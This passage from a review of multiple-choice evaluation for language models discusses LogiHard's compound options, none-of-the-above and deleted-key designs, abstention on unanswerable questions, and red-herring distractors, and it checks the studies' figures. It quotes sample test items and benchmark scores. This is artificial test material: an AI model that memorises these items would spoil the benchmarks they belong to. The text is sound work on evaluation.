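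Models also do worse on select-all items from official exams, whose answer keys avoid some of this doubt. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) tested 29 small and mid-sized models on licensing exams in traditional Chinese medicine, which include 2,386 items with at least two correct options out of five. The best model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 79.5% on single-answer items and 55.0% on multiple-answer items. By the formula for q, the lower guessing floor explains only about four points of that gap. Precision was higher than recall for most models, so they usually selected too few options. The models could write only 16 tokens per answer, too few to work through the options in writing.

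### Building compound options with LogiHard

Most labels in SATA-BENCH can be true or false independently of one another. Options that depend on each other seem harder. In *MMDM* (2026), a benchmark of decision tasks, five models did best at choosing tools, where each tool is suitable or unsuitable on its own. They did much worse when they had to work out logical relations between options or check whole plans. On 523 select-all questions that all five models could process in one piece, the highest exact-match rate was 36.9%.

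Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, turn ordinary single-answer items into items with dependent options. Their method, *LogiHard*, works as follows:

1. Turn the four original options into statements I to IV. Mark the key as true and the other three as false.
2. Combine the statements into new options, using "only", "or" and "not". Some of these are true and some are false.
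3. Mix the new options and ask the solver to select every true one.

Take the arithmetic item again, with the statements I (8), II (9), III (32) and IV (40). Only II is true.

| New option | Reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A. Only II | II is true and the rest are false | True |
| B. I or III | Both are false | False |
| C. II or IV | II is true, which is enough | True |
| D. Not II | II is true | False |
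| E. Not I and not IV | Both are false | True |
| F. None of the statements | II is true | False |

The correct selection is A, C and E. A script can generate many such items and their keys, because the original key determines whether each statement is true. The wording of the statements sets the difficulty. The easiest items use just "only" statements and the blanket denial in F, so exactly one option is true. Harder items add "or", then "not", then combinations such as E.

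### Results for twelve models

Liu and colleagues selected the 2,000 hardest of 6,235 exam questions, including questions from the Chinese civil service exam and the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They transformed 539 of them and left the others unchanged. Their software then chose each model's next item according to its earlier answers, using item response theory, a statistical model of ability and difficulty. These are the results for six of the twelve models and for 30 graduate-level volunteers:

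| Solver | Original exam questions | Hard items, unchanged | Hard items, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 84.0% | not tested | 79.5% |
| GLM-5 | 82.0% | 69.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5% | 57.5% | 31.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 74.2% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.1% | 56.8% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 59.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 78.5% | 51.7% | 5.0% |

Accuracy was 26 to 56 points lower on the combined items than on the unchanged hard items. By contrast, replacing the correct answer with a "none of the above" option throughout the full set of exam questions lowered no model's accuracy by more than two points.

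However, the unchanged and combined items come from different questions, which may differ in difficulty, so the fall on combined items is not a paired comparison. Each model answered at most about 60 combined items, so the margin of error on GLM-5's score is roughly 12 points.

The comparison with people has a similar problem. The volunteers answered a fixed set of 30 questions in both formats, while each model had its own selection. If the volunteers saw the original version first, they could also reuse its answer in the combined version. But the gap between 79.5% and 38.3% is large enough that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

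Liu and colleagues also applied the method to 128 MMLU questions in subjects including formal logic, law and medical ethics. Accuracy fell from 89.84% to 42.86%. No whole number of correct answers out of 128 gives 42.86%, so the second score must cover a different number of items.

### Whether early stopping explains the fall

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the fall to *early stopping*. They report that in 58.3% of responses to combined items, the model gave only one or two correct options even though it had identified others in its written reasoning. Accuracy was 31.2% on items with one correct option and 12.4% on items with more. They blame early stopping on training with single-answer questions, which rewards models for finding one correct option and gives them no practice in checking for more.

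But early stopping does no harm when only one option is correct. The twelve models averaged 62.5% on the unchanged hard items, about 31% on combined items with a single correct option, and 25.2% on all combined items. Most of the fall must therefore have other causes, such as different questions, misread options or faulty keys.

The 58.3% is also hard to reconcile with the other results. If that share of all responses had left out further correct options, at least as many responses would have been to items with several correct options, and overall accuracy could have been no higher than about 20%. The figure may be a share of wrong answers only.

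The accuracies for each kind of option are similarly puzzling. In the hardest tier, Liu and colleagues report 52.1% for "only", 48.3% for "or", 41.7% for "not" and 33.4% for combined "not" statements. Every item in this tier must contain an "or" option, so if the figures counted whole items, the tier's accuracy would be 48.3%, almost twice the average for all tiers.

These rates make more sense as the share of true options of each kind that the models selected. If its choices were independent, a model with these rates would select a true "only", a true "not" and a true combined "not" together about 7% of the time. That is roughly in line with the 12.4% accuracy on items with several correct options.

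### Whether memorised answers still help

Liu and colleagues argue that memorising the original answer does not help a model on a combined item. They say that a model that has only memorised that answer has a chance of success no higher than the number of correct options divided by the total number of options. In the worked item this limit is 50%, which is higher than any model's score. The formula is also wrong for exact match, because a random non-empty selection from six options has only a 1 in 63 chance of being correct.

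More importantly, a model can tell how the new options relate to the old ones, contrary to what the argument assumes, because the item prints all four statements and uses "only", "or" and "not" in roughly their everyday senses. A model that remembers 9 as the answer can mark II as true. If it assumes that the other three statements are false, as in any single-answer exam, it can judge all six options without doing any arithmetic. Remembering only the answer's letter would also be enough if the statements keep their original order.

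The method works against the associator described in the second section, which can only repeat a familiar answer. But a model that can also apply what it remembers doesn't have to solve the original problem, and when that problem is a hard exam question, solving it is the part that requires insight. Contamination can therefore still raise scores on combined items.

### Keys that treat the best answer as the only true one

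LogiHard's keys are correct only if one statement is true and the other three are false, which many exam questions don't guarantee. One published example asks which statement most effectively challenges a scholar's claim that smoking and drinking may not shorten lives. The original key is statement II, which says that the groups who avoid tobacco and alcohol also eat a poor diet. But statement III, which says that smoking and drinking are major causes of deadly cancers, plainly challenges the claim too.

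Claude Opus 4.6 recognised both challenges, so it rejected the option "Not III and not IV". The answer key marks that option as true because III was not the best answer to the original question. Liu and colleagues classify the response as a failure to find every correct option, but the model's answer is easier to defend than the key's.

Other items treat a statement that doesn't follow from the text as false. For example, if a text leaves open whether a person won a post, neither "This person won" nor "This person did not win" follows from it. An automated theorem prover checked the combined items, but the check can't detect this problem if it starts from the same true and false labels.

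### Reasoning or bookkeeping

In another published example, Claude Opus 4.6 made a clearer mistake. It solved a puzzle about which days five cars may drive and concluded that only statement I was true. It listed the options "Only I", "Not III" and "Not IV" as true but selected only the first, although the prompt had told it to select all correct options.

The model had already solved the problem, however, because "Only I" implies both of the other options. Exact match gives this response zero, the same as one that gets the puzzle wrong.

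The paper's own analysis of 408 failures supports this. Only 21.1% involved a misjudged statement, while 89.9% involved an error in turning the verdicts into a selection, and some involved both. Once a solver knows which statement is true, it can judge the new options by a fixed procedure, which is not reasoning under the strict definition of Nwadike and colleagues. Following that procedure reliably is useful, but a low score for it doesn't show that a model can't solve the original problem.

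A control could separate trouble with the original question from trouble with the compound options. The designer would tell the model which statement is true and ask it to judge the same compound options. Any remaining errors would come from losing track of which statements are true or from the wording of the options. A model that made few errors with this help but many without it would have trouble with the original question.

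## Taking the correct answer away

On ordinary multiple-choice questions, a model can score well by picking the option that looks best, even if it isn't sure the option is right. This strategy fails once the designer removes the correct answer, because the model then has to notice that none of the remaining options is right.

### Three ways to remove the key

Suppose the arithmetic item offers 8, 9, 32 and 40. A designer can substitute "none of the above" for either the correct answer or a randomly chosen option, or delete the correct answer without replacing it.

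| Design | Options shown | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Key replacement | 8, 32, 40, "None of the other answers" | The none-option |
| Random replacement, if the draw removes 9 | 8, 32, 40, "None of the above" | The none-option |
| Random replacement, if the draw removes 8 | 9, 32, 40, "None of the above" | 9 |
| Key deletion | 8, 32, 40 | Decline to choose, or point out that the answer is 9 |

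A solver that always chose the none-option would get a perfect score under key replacement but only 25% under random replacement. A solver that always declined would get a perfect score under key deletion. Key replacement and key deletion therefore need a control set that still includes the key.

Key replacement also fails to rule out memorisation. As in the second section, the associator correctly picks the none-option because it can't find 9 among the options. A solver that miscalculates 36/4 as 7 won't find its answer either, so it also picks the none-option and is marked correct.

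### Replacing every key

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 13,346 MMLU questions and in 950 unpublished questions at university-entrance level. They gave both versions to 16 models in English and Spanish. On the English MMLU, the models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy. Across all models and datasets, the loss ranged from 10% to 93%.

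These losses are relative, so they look larger than those in other studies. In absolute terms, average accuracy on the English MMLU fell from about 66% to 30%, or 36 percentage points. Relative losses can also understate how much weak models decline. Llama 2 7B fell from 40% to 29%, the third-smallest relative loss, but both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. By the formula for q in the first section, the share of answers it knew fell from 20% to about 5%.

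DeepSeek-R1-70B had the smallest relative loss on the English MMLU, 17%, which the authors interpret as a sign of strong reasoning. However, its original scores look too low. On elementary mathematics, its chance-corrected score rose from 0.21 on the original items to 0.64 on the altered ones. It also scored 60% on the unpublished questions in English but 77% on the same questions in Spanish. The prompt told every model to reply with only a letter, which may have been a problem for this model because it normally reasons at length. If so, part of its apparent robustness comes from underestimating its original accuracy.

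The authors also compare the two question sets to look for contamination. Models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU, which is public, and 50% on the unpublished questions. The authors attribute the difference to memorised MMLU items. But memorised items can't be the main cause of the losses, because models lost half their accuracy even on questions they are unlikely to have seen. Average losses were larger in translation than in the questions' original language, although the authors say the opposite. The loss on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and the loss on the unpublished questions was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

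### Scores below the guessing floor

GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 66% to 9%, and five other models also scored below 25% on the altered English MMLU. Ignorance can't explain such scores, because random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Suppose a model recognises that all three listed answers are wrong on a fraction r of items and then chooses the none-option. On the other items, it chooses the none-option with probability c. Its score is

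$$s = r + (1-r)c.$$

With s = 0.09, c can be at most 0.09, even if the model never detected a missing answer. GPT-3.5 therefore chose the none-option much less often than chance, regardless of its subject knowledge.

Models may avoid none-options for at least two reasons. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from exam questions that none-options are seldom correct. Models may also favour options whose words are associated with the stem, which a none-option lacks. In either case, a low score reflects both what a model knows and its tendency to avoid the none-option, and key replacement alone can't separate the two.

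A model's willingness to reject all the listed answers depends partly on how that option is worded. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* tested different wordings with the same correct answers removed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right on 32.3% of the altered items when the option read "None of the above" but on 13.4% when it read "Answer not found". GPT-4o mini's score ranged from 37.6% to 49.4% depending on the phrase.

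### When the none-option is wrong

The same study added the control that key replacement lacks by testing 28 models on three versions of MMLU questions: the original, one with a none-option in place of the correct answer, and one with a none-option in place of a distractor. All the models could reason in writing before answering. When the none-option was correct, they lost 30% to 50% of their accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When the none-option was wrong, scores stayed close to those on the original questions, with a correlation of 0.98 across models. So the presence of a none-option does little to lower accuracy by itself.

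The loss was 18% in college mathematics and 20% in high school mathematics, but 66.3% in business ethics. A solver can calculate the answer to a mathematics question before looking for it in the list, but it usually has to compare the options in business ethics, where the best of three poor ones may seem acceptable.

Some questions still have an acceptable option after the correct answer is removed. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind, with the options zygote, blastocyst, embryo and fetus. Without "fetus", "embryo" is a reasonable answer. The authors used GPT-4o to exclude questions like this, but its labels agreed with human ones on only 72.4% of a 200-question sample. They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for this agreement, which can't be right, because kappa corrects agreement for chance and can't be higher than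 the raw figure.

Training on questions with a none-option can raise the score without improving judgement much. After Llama 3 8B was trained on such questions, using pairs of good and bad responses, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the none-option was correct but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Some of the gain therefore probably came from choosing the none-option more readily. A designer can check for this by taking how often a model chooses the none-option when the correct answer is missing and subtracting how often it does so when the correct answer is present. The change-difference score makes a similar correction for added options.

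### Replacing an option at random

With random replacement, "none of the above" is the correct answer about as often as any other option, so neither favouring nor avoiding it is a good strategy. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) applied this method to six benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. The accuracy of 18 open-weight models fell by an average of 12.1 percentage points, with losses ranging from about 7 to 20 points.

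The average loss of 12.1 points is smaller than the 36 points lost under key replacement, but most of the altered items still contain their key. With four options, the draw removes it only a quarter of the time. If accuracy stayed the same on the items that kept their key, the loss on the items without it would be at least 48 points. The overall figure combines both kinds of item, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from each.

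Elhady and colleagues left questions unchanged if several options were acceptable but one was the best. These made up about 20% of the questions in MMLU and MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o mini labelled 4,000 examples, and the researchers trained a small classifier on three quarters of them. They labelled the rest by hand, and the classifier found over 98.9% of the best-answer questions among them. This filter is more careful than the one Sánchez Salido and colleagues used, which removed items only if the options already included a phrase such as "all of the above".

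The models also saw five solved examples, so that in most cases the none-option would be the correct answer in at least one. The chance of this is at most 76% for four-option questions and 41% for MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions, so most models tested on MMLU-Pro saw no such example.

On three versions of MMLU, the average loss was 5.6 points when models answered directly and 5.2 points when they reasoned in writing first (chain of thought). Elhady and colleagues conclude that written reasoning does not reduce the loss, but the average combines two opposite effects, and written reasoning seems to help models that have learned to use it. For the six *instruction-tuned* models, trained further to follow instructions, the loss fell from about 5.0 points to 3.3. For the six *base models*, trained only to continue text, it rose from 6.7 to 8.2. The two small reasoning models lost about 4 points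 without written reasoning and 2 to 2.5 points with it.

### None-options in tests for people

People also do worse when "none of the above" is the correct answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* cites an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which the average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%. This drop is about a third of the original score, close to the loss of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

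Some of this loss comes from avoiding "none of the above" as an answer. Little (2023), in *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students’ Confidence?*, reviews a study in which participants answered trivia questions with and without options. They got more questions right without options than when "none of the above" was the correct option. Evidently, some participants could recall the answer but still chose a wrong option.

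Little's own four experiments tested none-options as wrong answers and found no significant effect on scores. In the first, students answered 53% of questions with a none-option correctly, compared with 56% of ordinary ones. They were just as confident after each question, although they said at the end that the none-option had made them less confident. To keep students from learning to rule out the none-option, Little added filler questions so that it was correct one time in five, the chance rate for five options. Replacing a random option with the none-option also makes it correct at the chance rate.

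People and models thus show a similar pattern, doing much worse when the none-option is correct and almost no worse when it is wrong. Few people would conclude from this that the students can't reason, which is a reason to be careful about treating the loss as proof that a model can't. However, the similarity doesn't show that the causes are the same.

*A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* advises against "none of the above" options when a question calls for judgement and its options are not absolutely true or false. In such a question, the solver has to compare each option with every answer the list leaves out.

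### When a clinician checked the items

Medical questions often call for that kind of judgement. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked the modified questions and found that the new option was correct in only 68 of them. Without this check, even a perfect solver would have lost marks on about a third of the test. Given the sample size, the share of unsuitable questions in all of MedQA could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 42%.

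The researchers gave six models the 68 remaining questions in both versions and prompted them to reason step by step. Accuracy fell by 9 to 38 points:

| Model | Original | Key replaced | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The other three models lost 26.5, 33.8 and 36.8 points, but the article's text and table are inconsistent about which model lost how much. The sample is small. DeepSeek-R1's loss amounts to six questions, and its 95% confidence interval is 2.7 to 18.9 points.

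Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned would score the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is unchanged. That holds only if the model works out the answer before looking at the options. In the question they print, a solver can choose the original key, "Reassurance", just by finding it more suitable than the alternatives, but must be sure that no alternative is acceptable to choose the none-option. A doctor might find that harder too. The two versions may therefore still differ in difficulty, even though the clinician's check makes the keys trustworthy.

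### Newer models that lost almost nothing

The baseline experiment for LogiHard gave a very different result in May 2026. Liu and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above" in all 6,235 of their exam questions, and the twelve models lost about 0.7 points on average. GLM-5 lost the most, 1.85 points, while DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5 did slightly better on the altered questions.

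| Study | Questions | What models could write | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sánchez Salido and colleagues | MMLU, in English | One letter | −57 to −11 |
| Bedi and colleagues | 68 from MedQA | Step-by-step reasoning | −38 to −9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly logic exams | Up to 65,536 tokens | −1.9 to +0.7 |

Improvements in models may explain part of the difference. Most of the twelve are newer than any model in the other two studies, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues had already noticed that newer models tended to lose less. But something other than the model's age must matter, because DeepSeek-R1 appears in both of the later studies and lost 8.8 points on the medical questions while gaining 0.7 on the exam questions.

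The type of question probably accounts for much of the difference. In many logic questions, a solver can tell from the text whether an option follows, without knowing what the missing answer said. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found that, with the same prompt, o3-mini's chance-corrected score fell from 0.99 to 0.96 in high school mathematics but from 0.65 to 0.05 in literature.

Longer reasoning also seems to help. On the medical questions, the two reasoning models lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four lost between 26 and 38, although all six received the same step-by-step prompt. The models' age can't explain this gap, since Llama 3.3 70B came out less than two months before DeepSeek-R1. A model that reasons at length has more opportunity to work out an answer and check every option against it.

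The exam result also calls for some caution, because ten of the twelve original scores are exact multiples of half a percentage point. This would be very unlikely with 6,235 questions but normal with 200. Liu and colleagues may have rounded the scores, or they may have tested a sample, in which case each score has a margin of error of five or six points. Even with that margin, a drop as large as those in the earlier studies would have been visible.

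No single study varies the model, the questions and the length of reasoning separately. Testing the twelve newer models on the 68 medical questions would be an easy first step. So far, the results indicate only that replacing the correct answer no longer makes logic exams much harder for leading models, and that it may still make medical questions harder.

### Deleting the key and offering no way out

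A *no-valid-option item* lists only wrong answers, with no "none of the above" option to signal that the correct one may be missing. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) used these items in *Wait, that's not an option* to study what they call *reflective judgment*, the ability to question an instruction when following it would lead to a wrong answer.

One of their items is the question "What is 0+0?" with the options 1 and 4 and an instruction to respond with only A or B. The researchers used three versions of the instructions. In the *easy* version, they warned the model that the answer might not be among the options. In the *standard* version, they added nothing, and in the *hard* version, they told the model to choose an option even if both were wrong. They counted a response as reflective if it pointed out that no option was correct or gave the right answer, 0. In a control test, one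 of the two options was correct.

Most models solved the control items easily but rarely objected when both options were wrong. GPT-4o scored 100% on the control items and at most 0.9% on the items with two wrong options, whatever the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected in 99% of cases after a warning but almost never without one. When the researchers replaced the numeric options with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one of them every time.

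Base models often did better than their further-trained versions. The table shows how often each version gave a reflective response to the arithmetic items under the standard instructions. *Aligned* models are those that Góral and colleagues list as trained on human preferences between responses.

| Model family | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.0% | 39.0% |
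| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92.0% | 100.0% |

Góral and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful can weaken their reflective judgment. However, preference training doesn't always have this effect. DeepSeekMath's score fell to 12% after instruction tuning but reached 100% after preference training.

Base models may also score high simply because they have not been trained to follow instructions such as "respond solely with A or B". If a base model ignores the instruction and writes "0", the response counts as reflective, even if the model never considered the options. The comparison therefore partly measures how well models follow instructions. Prompt wording also had a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B gave a reflective response to 42.5% of one set of arithmetic items with the original prompt, but averaged 80.2% over six similar prompts.

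The researchers also gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and three without a correct option. Participants spotted 2.02 of the three on average, and 14 spotted none. The paper says over 80% of participants struggled with these questions, but its figures rule this out. The other 36 people must have spotted 101 of a possible 108, so at least 29 of them found all three. At most 21 of the 50, or 42%, missed any.

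### Whether choosing the least wrong option is a failure

If a prompt demands A or B, a model that picks the better of two wrong options has done what the user asked. It is odd to count that as an error under the hard instructions, which require a choice even if both options are wrong. The letter alone also doesn't show whether the model judged the option correct or only less wrong than the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results suggest that it could often detect that both options were wrong, since it nearly always objected when the prompt allowed it to.

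The argument for objecting anyway is that a user may take the letter as advice. Góral and colleagues asked models which approach they would recommend when cleaning with household bleach. Option A was to leave the container open indoors so that the fumes circulate, and option B was to mix the bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas. GPT-4o mini chose A, which is much safer than B, but someone who followed it would still breathe bleach fumes. A short warning is more useful here than following the format.

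Whether choosing a wrong option counts as a failure depends on how the answer will be used. In an exam with a fixed answer sheet, picking the least wrong option loses no marks and may earn one. When a person will act on the answer, the model should say that both options are wrong, even if the prompt asks for a single letter. If a benchmark allows only a letter and then penalises the model for giving one, it mostly measures whether the model breaks rules. To test whether the model recognises that the correct answer is missing, the designer should either let it decline or ask it afterwards whether the option it chose is correct.

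### Penalties and correct-conditioned analysis

In an October 2026 experiment, *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct answer from ten-option mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. Models could choose a remaining option or decline by writing "ABSTAIN". The prompt included a scoring rule of 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, along with an instruction to abstain if none of the choices was correct.

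The researchers began with 1,237 questions and removed 119, of which 47 had a faulty key and 72 had another option that might be correct. One question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The key is "1:04", but "15:60" is also an option, so a correct answer remains after the key is deleted. The researchers used ChatGPT and Gemini to help find such cases and made the final decisions themselves. Removing the 119 questions raised GPT-5's abstention rate from 82.5% to 88.4%, because more than a third of its apparent errors had been on those questions.

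A model may choose a wrong option because it could not answer the original question, or because it did not detect that the correct answer was missing. To separate these causes, Kim and Jung used a *correct-conditioned analysis*. They gave each model the original questions three times and analyzed only the ones it answered correctly every time.

| Model | Accuracy with the key present | Abstained, all questions | Abstained, questions it reliably solved |
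|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 54.5% |

For the stronger models, the last two columns are almost the same, so not knowing the answer explains few of their errors. GPT-5 chose a wrong option on about one in ten of the questions it had solved three times out of three. Ordinary accuracy was also a poor predictor of abstention. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash were almost equally accurate, but Claude chose a wrong option about twice as often when the correct one was missing.

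These rates may understate what the models can do, because Kim and Jung ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 5 at medium effort. With longer reasoning, the models might have noticed more often that the correct answer was missing. The small Qwen model's high rate is less certain than it looks, because only 76.9% of its responses to the altered questions were usable.

The test also can't detect a model that abstains too often, because models could abstain only on questions whose correct answer had been removed. The answer-pooling experiment described earlier avoided this problem by removing only some of the correct answers.

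### What the instructions change

Telling models to abstain if no choice was correct had a large effect. Kim and Jung compared this instruction with a prompt that gave only the scoring rule and another that told models to abstain if unsure. The table shows how often models chose a wrong option on questions they had reliably solved.

| Model | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure" | "If none … is correct" |
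|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Telling models to abstain when unsure often made little difference, perhaps because they had high confidence in their calculation and treated the list as certain to contain the result in some form. Telling them that the answer might be missing removes that assumption, but it also makes the test easier by showing them what to look for.

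The size of the penalty hardly mattered. GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option on about 13% of the questions it had reliably solved, whether the penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 points. The authors conclude that the problem doesn't depend on a particular penalty, but the penalties they tested were all small compared with the reward. If a model thinks its best option is correct with probability p, and a wrong answer costs c points, choosing that option beats abstaining when

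$$4p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{4+c}.$$

The confidence threshold for answering is 11% with a penalty of 0.5 points, 20% with a penalty of 1 and 33% with a penalty of 2. A model that suspected a misprint in the options could reasonably risk an answer under all three. With a penalty of 36 points, it would need to be more than 90% sure, which would better test whether models respond to the penalty for an error.

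The few results outside mathematics are worse. On 340 MMLU questions from various subjects, GPT-5 mini answered 94.0% correctly when the correct option was present but abstained on only 53.5% when it was removed. The comparison with mathematics is rough, because these questions had three options left instead of nine and differ in other ways, but it fits the subject differences in the none-option studies.

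### Missing answers in questions about videos

In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answers from questions about videos. They gave models the same questions with a printed none-option, with permission to reply "none", or with no hint. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported that the answer was missing in 33.9% of cases with the printed option, 43.6% with permission to reply "none" and 2.4% without a hint. Most of the other models never reported it without a hint. As in the arithmetic experiment, the prompt without a hint asked for one of the listed options, so the no-hint results are weak evidence about what the models recognised.

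Asking models to check each option against the video improved detection considerably. With a printed none-option, Qwen3-VL's detection rate rose from 17.4% to 48.2%, although its accuracy on the original questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. Its average response grew from about 8 tokens to more than 1,000.

Showing models more frames of a video raised accuracy when the key was present but lowered the detection rate when it was gone. To check whether the longer input was to blame, the researchers repeated the last of eight frames eight times, which hardly changed the result for Gemma 3 12B. Adding eight frames with new content did lower its detection rate. More detail may give a model more material that seems to support a wrong option.

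### Questions that have no answer at all

A question can also be unanswerable because of its stem. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that together contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. For example, a question about how much of a drug to give a dog includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer. A response counts as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty or points out the problem. A small Llama model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

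Further training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained an average of 24% less than the models they were built from. Letting them reason for longer raised their accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further. The models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

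This seems to contradict the none-option studies, in which reasoning models lost the least. A difference between the tasks may explain it. When an option is missing, more reasoning helps because a model that works out the answer gets a result that isn't on the list. If a fact is missing from the stem, the model can reach a result only by assuming something, and training that rewards correct final answers encourages this. A model that detects missing options may therefore still invent a missing fact, so a benchmark needs separate items for each. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) increased abstention, as the explicit instruction did in Kim and Jung's study.

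## Misleading material in the question itself

A solver can disregard tempting wrong options by working out the answer before reading them, but it still has to decide which details in the stem belong in the solution. A distractor in the stem therefore tests whether a model drops a familiar solution path when a detail makes that path irrelevant or wrong.

An *irrelevant addition* should leave the answer unchanged, while a *decisive change* should alter it. The jacket item from the third section can illustrate both:

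| Version | Wording | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The £80 price rises by 25%, and the new price then falls by 25% | £75 |
| Irrelevant addition | The same, plus "The shop also sells a scarf for £20" | £75 |
| Decisive change | The £80 price rises by 25% and then falls by 25% of the original price | £80 |

A model that skips unfamiliar details would get the scarf version right and the last version wrong. A model that uses every number it is given would have trouble with the scarf version. A test with only one kind of edit can therefore give a model credit for a bad habit.

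### Irrelevant clauses in school maths problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They then added *no-operation clauses*, statements that sound relevant but require no calculation. In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

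| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved versions of the same problem, without the clause, in the prompt. These examples showed every step the model needed. Several models still did no better, although some weaker ones improved considerably.

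### Red herrings in a graduate economics exam

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment with 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Each problem had four versions, with or without a *red herring* and with or without a request for an explanation. A red herring was a passage that looked relevant but changed neither the answer nor the method. The typical problem had 226 words, and the typical red herring had 37. Akimitsu gave each version to 38 models five times.

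Each problem served as its own control, because the versions with and without the red herring had the same answer and the same worked solution. In simplified form, Akimitsu's statistical model is

$$y = \beta_1 d + \beta_2 e + \gamma_m + \alpha_q + \varepsilon,$$

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, d is 1 if the red herring is present, and e is 1 if the prompt asks for an explanation. The terms γ and α absorb the ability of each model and the difficulty of each problem, and ε is the remaining variation. The effect of the red herring, β₁, was −12.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −18 to −7.

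| Prompt | Without the red herring | With the red herring | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 55.2% | 43.6% | 11.6 |
| Explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% | 13.1 |

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy but did not make the red herring less harmful. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse with the red herring, by as much as 27.3 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.2 points. When models explained their answers, the final answer followed from the stated reasoning almost as often with the red herring (84.6%) as without it (85.9%). A reader who checked only whether the explanation was coherent would have missed most of the additional errors.

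Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. The 17 models that reason at length by default lost 11.4 points of accuracy, compared with 13.9 for the five models with no reasoning mode, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the reasoning models started with higher accuracy. They lost 17% of their original accuracy, while the others lost 31%, so the conclusion depends on whether one measures the loss in points or as a share. The groups also contain different models, so running the same models with reasoning on and off would be a better test.

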